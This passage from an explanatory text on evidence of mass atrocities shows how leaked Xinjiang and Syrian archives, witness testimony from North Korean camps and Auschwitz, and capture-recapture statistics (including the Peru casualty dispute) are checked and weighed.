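Most records in a collection are older than the newest one, so they typically reach outsiders after a longer delay. About 70% of the bodies in the Damascus Dossier date from 2015 to 2017, so outsiders saw most of this evidence at least eight years late. ICIJ calls the dossier a leak, but its photographs run up to the month Assad fell, so the full set cannot have left Syria's security services before that month. Such an archive can help families and prosecutors, but it comes too late to help stop the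 abuse.

How records get out also affects who can vouch for them. A defector can explain how his office worked and what the numbers on a photograph mean, but a hacker never worked there and may have good reason to stay anonymous.

A controller who notices a leak can close the channel. In 2019 Zenz published research based on local government files he had obtained through social media networks in Xinjiang. Months later, the regional authorities ordered a clean-up of local data, moving files to offline systems and paying special attention to lists of detainees. Syria's government instead denied that the Caesar photographs were valid, ICIJ reports, and its photographers went on cataloguing dead prisoners for about 11 more years.

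### Orders and lists from Xinjiang

The China Cables reached ICIJ through a chain of exiled Uyghurs. They include a nine-page manual and four bulletins, which ICIJ describes as guidance on the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a surveillance program that analyses data about residents and flags people to the police. All five documents are marked "secret", the middle of China's three levels of secrecy.

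Zhu Hailun, then the region's head of security, approved the manual. He ordered staff to double-lock dormitory doors and to prevent escapes during lessons, meals, baths and toilet breaks. Other instructions cover keeping the programme secret and grading detainees with points, according to Radio Free Asia's *Newly Leaked Official Chinese Documents Include Operating Manual For Xinjiang Internment Camps*. In *A Xinjiang scholar's close reading of the China Cables*, Byler (2019) points out an order never to allow "abnormal deaths". The order suggests that senior officials thought such deaths were possible, but it does not show whether any occurred.

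The Xinjiang Police Files are far larger. An anonymous person hacked into the police networks of two counties, Konasheher and Tekes, and gave Zenz tens of thousands of files. They include instructions for camp police on what to do if detainees try to escape or cause trouble. Officers may fire a warning shot, but they must shoot dead anyone who ignores a spoken warning. These instructions are much harder to reconcile with the claim that the camps provide vocational training than satellite images of guard towers are.

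Zenz's team wrote a program that extracted data on about 301,000 people from 454 spreadsheets in the files. Konasheher had 184,803 adults from ethnic groups other than the Han Chinese majority. About 23,447 of them (12.7%) had at least one entry that pointed to internment or imprisonment, such as a detention date or the name of a camp. Requiring two such entries lowers the figure only to 22,762 (12.3%), so few of the cases depend on a single stray entry. The second entry is weaker confirmation if clerks copied entries from one spreadsheet to another, because they would have copied the mistakes too.

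There are also 5,074 police photographs of people from the county. By the same two-entry test, at least 2,884 of those people were in detention, including 15 minors. One girl was 14 when the police first detained her. The recorded reason was a connection to an existing police case, apparently her father's.

### Photographs of the dead in Syria

Caesar took 53,275 photographs with him in August 2013 and gave them to the Syrian National Movement, an opposition group. The group passed them to Human Rights Watch, which published its investigation as *If the Dead Could Speak* (2015). Only 28,707 of them show people who had died in government custody. The others show attack sites and the bodies of soldiers, other fighters and civilians, so treating the whole collection as photographs of dead prisoners would nearly double the number of such photographs.

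Each dead prisoner in the photographs has identification numbers, usually three, on the body or on a piece of paper. Human Rights Watch reports that a Syrian association logged the photographs body by body and counted at least 6,786 people, usually with four or five pictures each. Most had been prisoners of five intelligence branches in Damascus.

The Damascus Dossier covers the later years of the war. The German broadcaster NDR obtained more than 134,000 records from Syrian security services and shared them with ICIJ and other media organisations. The records include over 33,000 photographs of more than 10,200 bodies. Syrian staff had sorted the photographs by date and photographer and put detainee numbers in the folder names. ICIJ's data team counted those numbers by hand rather than counting bodies in the pictures, so the body count is only as accurate as the original filing.

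Twelve journalists then examined a random sample of 540 photographs, using a questionnaire that a forensic expert had helped to design. A second journalist reviewed every picture. Nearly three-quarters of the bodies showed signs of starvation, and two-thirds showed signs of physical harm. ICIJ says that the sample size allows for a confidence level of 98%. At that level, the margin of error for a share of about 75% is

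2.33 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 540) ≈ 0.043

or about four percentage points either way. This covers only the luck of the draw. It also applies to photographs rather than people, since a body with ten pictures was more likely to enter the sample than a body with one. If photographers took more pictures of badly injured prisoners, the sample overstates how common injuries were. Nor does the margin allow for mistakes by journalists judging starvation from a photograph.

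### Testing whether files are genuine

Investigators often start with metadata, the information a device stores with a file, such as the date or the camera's serial number. According to the metadata in the Xinjiang Police Files, a single Canon camera took pictures inside the Tekes detention centre between September 2017 and September 2018. Four of them, taken within four minutes, seem to show a security drill, from the police arriving to an interrogation in a restraint chair.

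Metadata is useful for putting pictures in order but weak evidence against forgery, because anyone can edit it. It can also be wrong by accident. The Irish Times' *Syria's disappeared* (2025) cautions that the dates and times stored with the Damascus photographs may not always be accurate. The Konasheher portraits have no camera metadata, only a time in each file name. Zenz sorted them by time and place and compared the backgrounds. Portraits taken at about the same time showed the same wall marks, doors and iron bars, and this match would be much harder to fake than a date.

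Matching photographs to named missing people is a stronger test. Human Rights Watch found 33 relatives and friends of 27 people in the Caesar photographs and verified those cases. It also interviewed 37 former detainees who had seen people die in custody, and four defectors from detention centres or military hospitals. The 27 victims are 0.4% of the dead and were not a random sample, so verifying their cases cannot show that every picture shows what it appears to. But the relatives had no part in making the archive, and a forger would have needed convincing pictures of particular missing people.

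Zenz matched 209 of the people in the Konasheher portraits to identity numbers in other sources. This is limited corroboration, because 195 of the matches came from the local government files that he had obtained himself. The other 14 came from government websites, an unsecured company database and the Xinjiang Victims Database, a public register used by relatives abroad.

The Chinese government has partly confirmed that register. At a press conference in April 2021, officials said that 10,708 of the 12,050 people listed were real, and that the rest were fabricated. They said 3,244 had received criminal sentences (UN human rights office, OHCHR, 2022). They did not publish the names, so relatives could not tell who was in which group.

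A third test is to match the places in photographs to real buildings. Human Rights Watch used satellite images and landmarks to confirm that pictures came from the sites in Damascus that Caesar had named, according to Quartz's *Thousands of photos offer evidence of murder by the Syrian government*. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* located the Tekes detention centre from a photograph in the police files. Two grey doors in the photograph match the satellite view. One police plan divides a Konasheher camp into areas A to D, and a staff list assigns officers to four floors in each. Satellite images likewise show four large buildings with four floors each. A forger could have made the plan from the same images, so the photographs are better evidence.

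Forensic examination of photographs can help establish what happened to the people in them. Pathologists working with Human Rights Watch found evidence of blunt force, suffocation and starvation in the Caesar photographs, and one gunshot wound to the head. Starvation takes weeks, so a bombing alone cannot explain the emaciated bodies. The pathologists could not tell from the bodies who had withheld the food, so investigators also needed the identification numbers, the hospital buildings and the defectors' accounts.

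Finally, the files should agree with one another. Chinese identity numbers contain the holder's date of birth and sex, so Zenz's team could check them against the faces. They found a few obvious mismatches, such as young children with an older adult's number. Zenz considers such errors normal for government records from Xinjiang. That is reasonable, but it weakens the test, because a forger could make the same errors.

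### Objections to the Xinjiang files

The Chinese embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news". ICIJ had asked several experts to examine them, including Zenz and James Mulvenon, a specialist at a US defence firm. Two people who knew Zhu's signature said the one in the documents was his. Former detainees also confirmed what the documents described. Their evidence matters more to a sceptic than the opinions of the unnamed intelligence sources ICIJ also consulted.

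Critics of the Xinjiang Police Files have focused on their origin. The Libertarian Institute's *Credibility and the 'Xinjiang Police Files'* objects that the hacker is anonymous, that Zenz led the team that authenticated the files, and that the peer-reviewed study cited to support them is Zenz's own article. These facts are not in dispute. Zenz also works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an anti-communist organisation that published much of the material.

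Zenz replies that the hacker feared for their safety, acted alone and set no conditions on publication. He points out that journalists from 13 media organisations made their own checks. In ChinaFile, he also cites the number of files, the detail in the photographs, and the overlap with earlier leaks. The overlap is less independent than the other evidence, because Zenz obtained, published or helped to authenticate several of those leaks. But readers can compare the photographs with satellite images without relying on any of his judgements.

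Zenz raises the possibility that someone might leak forgeries to discredit research on Xinjiang. He answers that only the Chinese government could have produced so much material. This is a good argument that most of the collection is genuine, but a forger could still hide one false document among thousands of real ones. Any file that is the only evidence for an important claim therefore needs its own check.

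Some of the most important files are also the hardest to check. They include speeches from June 2018 by Zhao Kezhi, China's minister of public security, and Chen Quanguo, then Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary. Zenz considers Zhao's speech perhaps the most important document because it implicates Xi Jinping, China's leader, in the mass internment. Official reports confirm that the meetings for both speeches took place, and a summary on a local government website repeats key phrases from Zhao's. Zenz concedes that Zhao's speech is still difficult to corroborate fully from open sources. The photographs and spreadsheets can be checked in many more ways, so they deserve more confidence than any single line from the speeches.

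### How the UN weighed documents against interviews

OHCHR published its assessment of Xinjiang on 31 August 2022, after seeking access to the region since 2018. It used Chinese laws and statistics, satellite images, leaked files and 40 interviews. Twenty-six of the interviewees said they had been detained or had worked in facilities in Xinjiang since 2016.

The office considered the China Cables, the Xinjiang Police Files and three other leaked collections. It verified some of the documents and judged them highly likely to be authentic. It could not verify others, though it saw no sign that they were false. It did not base any finding on a leaked document alone.

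The Karakax List, for example, is an unsigned, undated spreadsheet that gives reasons for interning 311 people in one county, such as having too many children, wearing a veil, or applying for a passport and then not leaving the country. Such a file would be easy to dismiss on its own, but former detainees told OHCHR that officials had given them similar reasons, and The Diplomat (2022) notes that much larger databases later supported the list.

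The office relied mainly on its interviews for evidence of torture. Two-thirds of the 26 former detainees described treatment that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment, including being beaten with electric batons while strapped to a chair. OHCHR also found accounts of rape credible, but it could not verify accounts of suspicious deaths.

Some of the evidence on imprisonment was public from the start. Reports by Xinjiang's prosecutors show that courts sentenced 8,136 people in 2016 and 86,655 in 2017 to more than five years in prison, life imprisonment or death. The figures cover all crimes, so they don't show how many of the convictions were for terrorism or "extremism".

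OHCHR concluded that the authorities had arbitrarily detained members of Uyghur and other mainly Muslim communities on a large scale, at least from 2017 to 2019, and that allegations of patterns of torture were credible. It said the detentions might constitute international crimes, "in particular crimes against humanity". It could not confirm how many people had been detained in total or the government's claim that the training centres had closed. VICE reported that China responded with a 131-page rebuttal. China's foreign ministry called the assessment a "patchwork of disinformation", according to Fana Broadcasting Corporate's *OHCHR assessment report on Xinjiang region has no credible basis*.

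The rule against relying on a single leaked source protected the assessment from a well-made forgery. It also limited what the assessment could establish, because former detainees can describe their own camp but cannot count everyone held in a county. The 12% figure for Konasheher comes from spreadsheets, and OHCHR reported it without adopting it.

### What nobody wrote down

An institution records what its managers want to count, or want others to believe. Camp rules in Konasheher say that detainees should have enough to eat, but former detainees describe constant hunger. Konasheher's written procedures mention police batons, while photographs from Tekes show guards with large wooden clubs. Women told OHCHR that rapes took place in separate rooms without cameras, so even a complete copy of the surveillance footage would not have shown them.

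Records can also document a death in detail without identifying the person who died. The Damascus photographs yielded only 323 names, about 3% of the number of bodies. A detainee number is little use to a family without the register that links it to a name. NDR gave the names the journalists found to four organisations that work on behalf of victims and their families, including the UN institution for missing people in Syria.

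Archives have gaps too. The Caesar photographs stop in August 2013, and those in the Damascus Dossier start in 2015. Together they show about 17,000 dead detainees, while ICIJ says at least 160,000 Syrians were arrested and disappeared during the war. Nobody can therefore estimate total deaths by counting photographs. In the Xinjiang case, the hacker recovered most but not all of the pictures in an encrypted folder whose name refers to 6,131 people. As with the missing graves at El Fasher, the absence of a record is informative only if the archive would normally contain one.

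Orders given orally may leave no record, though the people who heard them may still talk. In a speech in May 2017, Chen told police to shoot dead anyone who tried to escape, even by running a few steps. Outsiders can read this order because someone transcribed the speech and the transcript ended up on a police computer. Without it, they would have had the camps' own instructions but would have had to guess how high up the policy began. Historians have never found a written order from Hitler for the murder of Europe's Jews, and most infer that he gave his approval orally.

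## Witnesses who got out

When an official gives an order aloud and nobody writes it down, the testimony of the people who heard it may be the only evidence of it. Testimony is a person's account of what they saw, heard or went through. It is first-hand if the witness was there and hearsay if someone else told them. Hearsay can support a first-hand account, but a rumour repeated by fifty people should be counted only once.

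Ahn Myong-chol, a former guard in North Korea's political prison camps, has given both firsthand and secondhand evidence. He says that he was taught in training an instruction from the country's founder, Kim Il-sung, to eliminate class enemies "through three generations", and that he saw it displayed on large boards in several camps. He also says that Kim first gave the instruction in an unpublished speech to security officials in 1958, which he can only have learned from others. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the commission of inquiry* (2014) cites some support for this from the journal of the Soviet ambassador, who noted on 1 March 1958 that Kim was about to address security officials on the struggle against "counterrevolutionary elements". The journal makes it likely that Kim gave a speech, but it doesn't contain the instruction, which other sources date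 to 1972.

### What each witness could have seen

Prisoners know how guards treated them, but often know little about the system that held them. Kim Hye-sook was 13 when security agents took her to Camp 18, where her family was already imprisoned. She spent 28 years there, hungry and doing forced labour. Guards warned prisoners that they would be executed for asking why they had been arrested. When her father asked, the guards took him away, and the family never saw him again. She learned why she had been imprisoned only after her release in 2001, when a relative told her that her grandfather had fled to South Korea during the Korean War.

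Guards know the rules and the punishments, and they may have worked in several camps. They also have a motive to play down their own actions. Officials in the capital have seen the paperwork, though they may never have visited a camp. One former official told the UN commission that, according to statistics from the police ministry's corrections bureau, few of the ministry's officials imprisoned in a purge in the late 1990s survived.

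Officials can also explain what the records mean. North Korea told the UN in 2024 that its criminal law has no such term as "political prison camp", which may be literally true. A former law enforcement official told Kim, Lee and colleagues at KINU, a South Korean state research institute, that official papers call the people sent to the camps "kwanliso targets", and that he first heard the words "political prison camp" in South Korea. Their study, *North Korea's Political Prison Facilities*, also reports that a 1993 police handbook on registering residents mentions kwanliso.

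Bystanders include neighbours, suppliers and relatives. One woman told the commission that agents took her whole family, including children aged two and four, to Camp 12 in 1981. She thought they had spared her because she had married into another family. She could say who disappeared and when, but not what happened to them. Foreign diplomats and aid workers in North Korea usually see even less, since the authorities restrict where they go and whom they meet.

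Prisoners witness what happens indoors and at night, and may do so for years. Satellites can't see into cells, and camp managers seldom write down that they are starving someone. Former detainees told the UN that North Korean officials regularly falsified documents to record deaths in custody as natural. Prisoners can say whether a beating was a punishment for one person or a daily routine, and can sometimes tell whether hunger was deliberate. Kim Gwang-il, a former inmate of an ordinary North Korean prison, testified that guards apparently had orders to cut the rations of particular prisoners to kill them. He named two who died this way, and no image would have distinguished their deaths from the effects of a bad harvest.

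### The commission of inquiry

The UN Human Rights Council set up its commission of inquiry on North Korea in March 2013. Michael Kirby, a retired Australian judge, chaired it, and the other members were Sonja Biserko of Serbia and Marzuki Darusman of Indonesia. North Korea refused them entry and China would not let them visit its side of the border, so nearly all their evidence on how North Koreans were treated came from witnesses who had left the country.

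The commission took the unusual step of holding public hearings, in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, where more than 80 witnesses and experts testified. It also held over 240 confidential interviews, mainly with people who feared for relatives at home. The commission invited North Korea to attend and question the witnesses. North Korea did not reply, though its state news agency called the testimony fabricated. The commissioners put that accusation to the witnesses and published recordings and transcripts so that anyone could judge the answers. In an article on the lessons of the inquiry, Kirby (2014) recommends a transparent method and public spoken testimony.

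The commission's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds", which meant having a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would lead a reasonable and ordinarily prudent person to believe that something had happened. This is lower than the standard for a criminal indictment, let alone a conviction. For each incident, the commission generally required one credible first-hand source and independent corroboration from at least one other credible source. For patterns of conduct, it wanted several first-hand sources. In the few cases that did not meet these requirements, it named its sources.

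The commission also judged the witness separately from the information. It first asked whether the person was trying to tell the truth, considering their interests, their age at the time, any trauma, and how they knew what they claimed to know. It then asked whether the account was coherent and fitted the other evidence. An honest witness who was mistaken could still fail this second test.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the commission of inquiry on human rights* (2014) concludes that North Korea committed crimes against humanity under policies set at the highest level of the state, and that the crimes were continuing. Those in the political prison camps included extermination, enslavement, torture, rape and forced abortion. The commission found that testimony from guards, inmates and neighbours disproved the government's denial that the camps existed, and it used satellite images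 to confirm that four camps were still operating. It had asked more technologically advanced states for sharper images than those available commercially, but did not receive them.

### Fewer witnesses after 2020

North Korea tightened its border with China from 2014 and closed it in 2020 in response to COVID-19, with orders to shoot people who tried to cross. More than 1,000 North Koreans reached South Korea in 2019. Only 96 arrived in the first half of 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; North Korea* (2026), and most of them had already lived in other countries for several years. The number of arrivals therefore overstates how much recent evidence is coming out, because these witnesses can't give first-hand accounts of what happened after they left.

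The UN could still find people to interview. Its human rights office, OHCHR, spoke to 175 escapees for a February 2025 report, according to The Korea Times (2025). *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (OHCHR, 2025), the office's ten-year follow-up to the commission, draws on interviews with 314 victims and witnesses who had left since 2014. The office found that surveillance had increased, that at least six new laws had extended the death penalty, and that the authorities had executed people for distributing foreign media.

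Some witnesses also described improvements. Former detainees said that guards were slightly less violent, that detention centres had installed cameras, and that judges increasingly addressed defendants by name instead of by number. These reports are fairly credible because most escapees dislike the government and have little reason to flatter it. But the same witnesses said that complaining about an official was still dangerous, and that food and medical care had not improved.

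The follow-up contains much less about the kwanliso. OHCHR calls information on them "very limited". It confirmed through monitoring, including satellite images, that at least four were operating, and it had some reports of shorter sentences and of the release of prisoners' children and grandchildren. The evidence on ordinary prisons is better because people leave them. For the camps, researchers still depend on a handful of witnesses, some of whom left long ago. Kim and colleagues consulted Ahn repeatedly for their recent study, but he fled in 1994, so his firsthand knowledge is more than 30 years old.

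### Shin Dong-hyuk

Shin Dong-hyuk was the best-known witness to the camps. He told the commission in Seoul that he was born in Camp 14 after guards arranged a relationship between his parents, and that he had never questioned his imprisonment because he knew nothing else. Harden's 2012 best-seller, *Escape from Camp 14*, had already made his story famous. The Independent's *North Korean defector Shin Dong-hyuk admits 'inaccuracies' in bestselling tale of torture* calls him the only person known to have escaped from a "total control zone", the part of the camp system whose prisoners are not supposed to be released.

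In January 2015 Shin admitted that parts of this account were untrue. He still said that he was born in Camp 14 and that guards had tortured him, but he now said that he had lived in two neighbouring camps, 14 and 18, and had escaped to China twice instead of once. The journalist Steve Han reported that Shin dated his earlier escape attempts to 1999 and 2001, both from Camp 18. Shin had also said that he witnessed the execution of his mother and brother in Camp 14, but he now placed himself in Camp 18 at that time.

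Harden attributes the changes in Shin's story to trauma and shame. Shin had settled on "a sanitized version" of his life because the rest was too painful to tell, according to News Sniffer's copy of *Trauma, shame made North Korean defector alter story, author says*. Harden had warned readers from the start that Shin had repeatedly lied to him, and two chapters of the original book present Shin as an unreliable narrator. By the time Shin changed his story, he was already a key source for major reports on the camps, so those reports could not corroborate one another on claims for which they all relied on him.

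North Korea had been trying to discredit Shin for some time. In October 2014 it broadcast an interview in which his father called him a liar and denied that the family had ever lived in a labour camp, Rappler reports. Shin replied that the authorities must have coerced his father. After the retraction, a North Korean human rights association said that Shin had "self-exposed" the weakness of the case against the country and that the commission's findings were invalid.

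The broadcast supported part of Shin's new story. Curtis Melvin, the blogger who first drew attention to Ch'oma-bong, knew North Korea's administrative districts well enough to see why the father's words mattered. One Free Korea's *Forgive Shin Dong Hyok the man* (2015) argues that the video in effect confirmed that Shin had grown up in a different camp from the one he had named. The government had strong reason to avoid linking the family to any camp, so a detail that placed them near one is more believable than the father's denial.

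Kirby replied that Shin was one of 300 witnesses and that the other evidence was "overwhelming", according to the South China Morning Post's *UN panel on North Korean abuses says report still stands*. He told CNN that only two paragraphs of the 400-page report dealt with Shin's testimony, and that the dispute was over "triple horror or double horror", VICE News reported. Darusman also stood by the findings, according to Vatican Radio (2015).

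We can check Kirby's reply by removing Shin's testimony and seeing which findings lose their support. The detailed findings quote him to illustrate the rule that the state punishes three generations of a family. That finding stands without him, because the other evidence includes Ahn's training, the case of Kim Hye-sook's grandfather, and a witness whose family the authorities arrested in 1975 with about 300 others in an operation against descendants of landowners and other "class enemies". The general finding of torture and starvation in the camps also stands. The Christian Science Monitor's *Celebrated Korean gulag defector changes story. Does that change the truth?* notes that dozens of other escapees had described such abuse.

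Kirby's figure of 300 is less reassuring about Camp 14 itself, because most of those witnesses had never been in a kwanliso. They testified about hunger, border crossings, abductions or ordinary prisons. Hardly anyone else could describe a total control zone from a prisoner's point of view, so doubts about Shin leave outsiders much less sure of what life there is like. The commission had also accepted as truthful an account that Shin later withdrew in part, which shows that its checks were fallible. North Korea's conclusion doesn't follow from that, since a false detail from one person can't make the others' accounts untrue.

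### Who is missing

When the commission did its work, at most 30,000 North Koreans had left the country, roughly one for every 800 people still there. Most came from the provinces along the Chinese border, so the commission knew more about those provinces than about the rest of the country. Escapees also needed time to reach safety and find the courage to talk, so the commission could not confirm many recent allegations.

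The prisoners who got out differ in important ways from those who did not. Former detainees of Camp 18 can testify because the authorities released most of its prisoners. Camp 16 has no known escapee and no such witnesses. Camp 22, which closed around 2012, has almost none. The commission found no information that anyone had been released from Camp 22, and could not establish what had happened to its large population. Testimony from one surviving prisoner could probably have settled much of the question. Some observers thought the authorities had moved the prisoners to other camps. Others noted that images showed no new building on that scale, and alleged that many prisoners had starved after officials diverted the camp's food in 2009 and 2010.

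Suppose a camp has a milder zone and a harsher one, with 1,000 prisoners in each. Over ten years, 200 people die in the milder zone and 700 in the harsher, and the authorities release people only from the milder zone. Everyone who gets out will truthfully report that one prisoner in five died there, but the death rate for the whole camp is 900 out of 2,000, or 45%. Interviewing more people from the milder zone would make the 20% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 45%.

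The dead are missing from the testimony about every zone, including the milder one. Survivors of any camp are more likely than those who died to have been young or strong, or to have had easier work or a useful relationship with a guard. Their own experience was therefore probably better than average, although they can also report the deaths they saw.

A controller can also silence people who have already escaped. Most potential witnesses outside North Korea were afraid to speak to the commission even in confidence, because they feared for their families and assumed agents were still watching them. To protect relatives, the commission in principle heard in public only from people who had no close family left in North Korea, and it turned away some who were willing to take the risk, which widened the gap in the public record. Former officials, who know the most about orders, were often particularly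 reluctant to appear. The commission also thought it had captured only part of the violence against women, because victims still faced stigma and shame.

Relying on witnesses who left can also make a country look worse than it is. People who risk their lives to leave are likely to have had worse experiences than those who stay, or at least to resent the country more. The commission acknowledged that most of its witnesses had an unfavourable opinion of the authorities, and tried to compensate by reading what North Korea had told other UN bodies. This bias matters more for claims about ordinary life than for claims about the camps, because prisoners do not stay there by choice.

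### Testing an account

Interviewers usually begin with open questions, because a leading question can suggest the answer to the witness. They also question people separately. If two former prisoners independently describe the same punishment cell, the most likely explanation is that both saw it. Small disagreements about dates or distances are normal. Identical wording is more worrying, since it suggests that the witnesses have talked to each other or read the same book. Once Shin's story was a best-seller, it became harder to rule out that other witnesses' accounts had been influenced by it.

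Another test is to ask a witness to draw the site from memory before seeing any images, then compare the drawing with a satellite image from the time the witness was there. Kim and colleagues did something similar for Camp 18. They checked its facilities in satellite images alongside the accounts of former detainees, and their study includes schematic maps of the camp. They report that Camp 18 never fully closed but moved to Kaechon around 2006. The commission had placed Ch'oma-bong in the same district and suggested that prisoners from Camp 18 might have gone there. Bermudez and colleagues dated the camp in that valley to about 2007. If the Kaechon site and Ch'oma-bong are the same place, as seems likely, former prisoners may now have supplied the testimony that the image analysts lacked.

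A good map shows that a witness knows the place, but not when they were there or what the guards did to them. Shin had lived in Camp 14 by either version of his story, so he could have drawn it accurately and still given the wrong dates for everything that happened to him. Maps have also become a weaker test as free satellite images have spread, because a careful impostor could study the site at home.

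Investigators can test whether a new witness was there by keeping some details from earlier testimony to themselves. Suppose several former prisoners have mentioned an odd nickname for a guard, and nobody has published it. A new witness who was there might mention it unprompted half the time, while someone who wasn't might have a 5% chance of having picked it up elsewhere. If the witness uses the nickname, the odds that they were there rise tenfold. If they don't, the odds fall only by about half, because many real prisoners wouldn't mention it either.

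This method conflicts with the openness that Kirby recommends, because investigators can no longer use a detail to catch impostors once it appears in a public transcript. The commission combined public hearings with a larger number of confidential interviews, which let outsiders judge some of the witnesses while keeping other details private.

### Two escapees from Auschwitz

Witnesses are usually much better at describing what happened than at counting the victims. Alfréd Wetzler and Rudolf Vrba, two Slovak Jews, escaped from Auschwitz in April 1944 and reached the Jewish Council in Slovakia. By most accounts, council members questioned them separately and checked their statements against lists of deported Jews. The resulting document was about 40 pages long. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Holocaust* calls it one of the earliest and most detailed descriptions of the gas chambers, and one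 of the first attempts to estimate the number of people killed in the camp.

Many who read the *Report by Alfred Wetzler and Rudolf Vrba* (1944) did not believe it at first, as had happened with earlier reports of the Holocaust. Its introduction explains that Hungarian Jews put little trust in it, and that the deportation of about 440,000 people from Hungary, most of them to Auschwitz, went ahead from mid-May. After the Swiss press published the report, Allied pressure led Hungary's regent, Miklós Horthy, to halt the deportations in early July.

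Wetzler and Vrba estimated that about 1,765,000 Jews had died in the gas chambers of Birkenau, the largest part of Auschwitz, between April 1942 and April 1944. Franciszek Piper, who led historical research at the Auschwitz museum, later used transport records to estimate that the Germans deported about 1.1 million Jews to Auschwitz during the whole war and killed about a million of them. About 430,000 of the deportees came from Hungary after the two men escaped. At most 670,000 Jews could therefore have arrived by April 1944, so Wetzler and Vrba's estimate was more than two and a half times too high.

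The error was not the same for every country:

| Country | Killed by April 1944 (Wetzler and Vrba) | Deported to Auschwitz in the whole war (later research) |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 30,000 | 27,000 |
| Greece | 45,000 | 55,000 |
| Netherlands | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| France | 150,000 | 69,000 |
| Poland | 900,000 | 300,000 |

The way they counted probably explains much of this. The camp gave serial numbers to prisoners it selected for work, and Wetzler and Vrba, who had worked as clerks, remembered which numbers had gone to which transports. But the SS did not number the people it sent straight to the gas chambers, so to estimate how many had died, the two men had to guess how many people had been on each train and subtract those who received numbers. They knew the Slovak transports best, because both men came from Slovakia and Wetzler had arrived on one of those trains. There were many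 Polish transports, and the SS killed most of the people on them on arrival.

Historians' estimates have also been disputed. In 2002 the German journalist Fritjof Meyer argued that only about 510,000 people died at Auschwitz. Piper published a rebuttal, and *How Many People Died in Auschwitz?*, from the French anti-denial website PHDN, criticises Meyer for relying on a document without checking the primary source. Neither the escapees' overestimate nor Meyer's low figure casts doubt on the gas chambers, which Wetzler and Vrba described from their own observations and the accounts of prisoners who worked there.

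Vrba's later memories are less certain than the report. He wrote in his memoirs that he had heard guards talk about the coming murder of Hungary's Jews, and that he escaped partly to warn them. This threat does not appear in the report of April 1944, and the historians Miroslav Kárný and Randolph Braham have questioned his recollection. He may have told the council and nobody wrote it down, or later events may have changed how he remembered his escape. The report is not enough to settle which, but it does show what the two men were willing to put on record within weeks of escaping, before they knew what would happen to Hungary's Jews.

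## Estimating how many were harmed

Wetzler and Vrba had to guess how many people the SS had killed without registering them. Most atrocities also leave no complete list of victims, and the people missing from the lists often died in remote places or left no relatives to report them. Statisticians can still estimate the total if they have several incomplete lists, or if they know roughly how many people would otherwise be alive.

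### Lists that overlap

A biologist can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. This method is called capture-recapture. Human rights statisticians apply it to lists of victims and call it multiple systems estimation. Prosecutors used such estimates as evidence at the trial of Slobodan Milošević, the former president of Yugoslavia.

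Suppose a church has recorded the names of 400 people killed in a conflict, a human rights group has recorded 300, and 60 names are on both lists. The church has found 60 of the group's 300 victims, or 20%. If it has also found 20% of all victims, its 400 names are 20% of 2,000. As a formula:

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (400 × 300) / 60 = 2,000

Here N is the estimated number of victims, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of names they share. The two lists contain 640 different people (400 + 300 − 60), so an estimated 1,360 victims are on neither.

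This works only if both lists cover the same killings and everyone on them is a real victim. The statisticians must also match the names correctly. If they miss 10 of the 60 matches because of different spellings, the estimate rises to 2,400. The lists must be independent, meaning that being on one makes a victim neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Finally, at least one list must have had the same chance of including every victim.

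The last two conditions often fail, because some victims are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there really were 2,000 victims, half in towns and half in remote villages, and both organisations work mostly in the towns:

| | True number | Church's list | Rights group's list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towns | 1,000 | 360 | 250 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Villages | 1,000 | 40 | 50 | 2 | 1,000 |
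| Whole country | 2,000 | 400 | 300 | 92 | 1,304 |

The lists tend to include the same people, so they share more names than independent lists would, which makes the estimate for the whole country about a third too low. When lists tend to include different people, the estimate is too high.

Estimating the towns and villages separately fixes the problem here, but the village figure then depends on two shared names. With only one shared name the estimate would double, and with none the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate. A single list, however long, gives only a minimum.

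A third list can reveal that two lists are not independent. Suppose a ministry later names 1,000 of the victims, half in the towns and half in the villages, and 200 of those names are also on the church's list and 150 on the rights group's. Comparing the ministry's list with either of the others gives an estimate of 2,000, but comparing those two with each other still gives 1,304. That estimate is lower because the church's and the rights group's lists overlap more than independent lists would. The church has 20% of the ministry's names and the rights group has 15%, so if their lists were independent, about 30 of the ministry's names would be on both, rather than the 46 that are.

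Statisticians usually correct for this with a log-linear model, which measures how strongly being on one list is associated with being on another. With three lists, the model assumes that the association between the church's list and the rights group's list is as strong among the people the ministry missed as among the people it recorded. In this example the correction gives exactly 2,000. In a real case nobody can check the assumption, because it concerns people who are on no list.

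This method requires at least two organisations that can collect names separately. In a closed domain, the controller can usually stop anyone else from making a list, so it tends to become available only after the controller has lost power or the fighting has ended.

### The dispute over Peru

From 1980 to 2000 the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group, fought the Peruvian state. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission had six lists of people killed or disappeared: its own and those of the ombudsman, the Red Cross and three human rights organisations. A team of 18 people matched the names and found 21,951 different victims. In 2003 the commission estimated that the true number was 69,280, with a 95% confidence interval of 61,007 to 77,551. It attributed 31,331 of the estimated deaths to the Shining Path and 20,458 to the state.

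This division of blame was surprising because state forces in Guatemala, El Salvador and Argentina had killed many times more people than the guerrillas had, according to *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019). It was also the weakest part of the estimate, because 9,034 of the 9,336 known victims of the Shining Path were on the commission's own list and few were on any other. One of the human rights organisations attributed 92.5% of the killings it had recorded to the state and only 2.5% to the Shining Path.

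The commission divided Peru into 59 regions. In 50 of them, the lists shared too few Shining Path victims for a direct estimate. So the commission estimated the combined number of killings by the state and the Shining Path, then subtracted its estimate for the state alone.

Silvio Rendón objected to this subtraction in *Capturing correctly* (2019). He estimated the Shining Path's killings directly in the nine regions where the lists overlapped enough, and extrapolated to the rest of the country. He estimated about 48,000 deaths in total and found that the state had killed more people than the Shining Path.

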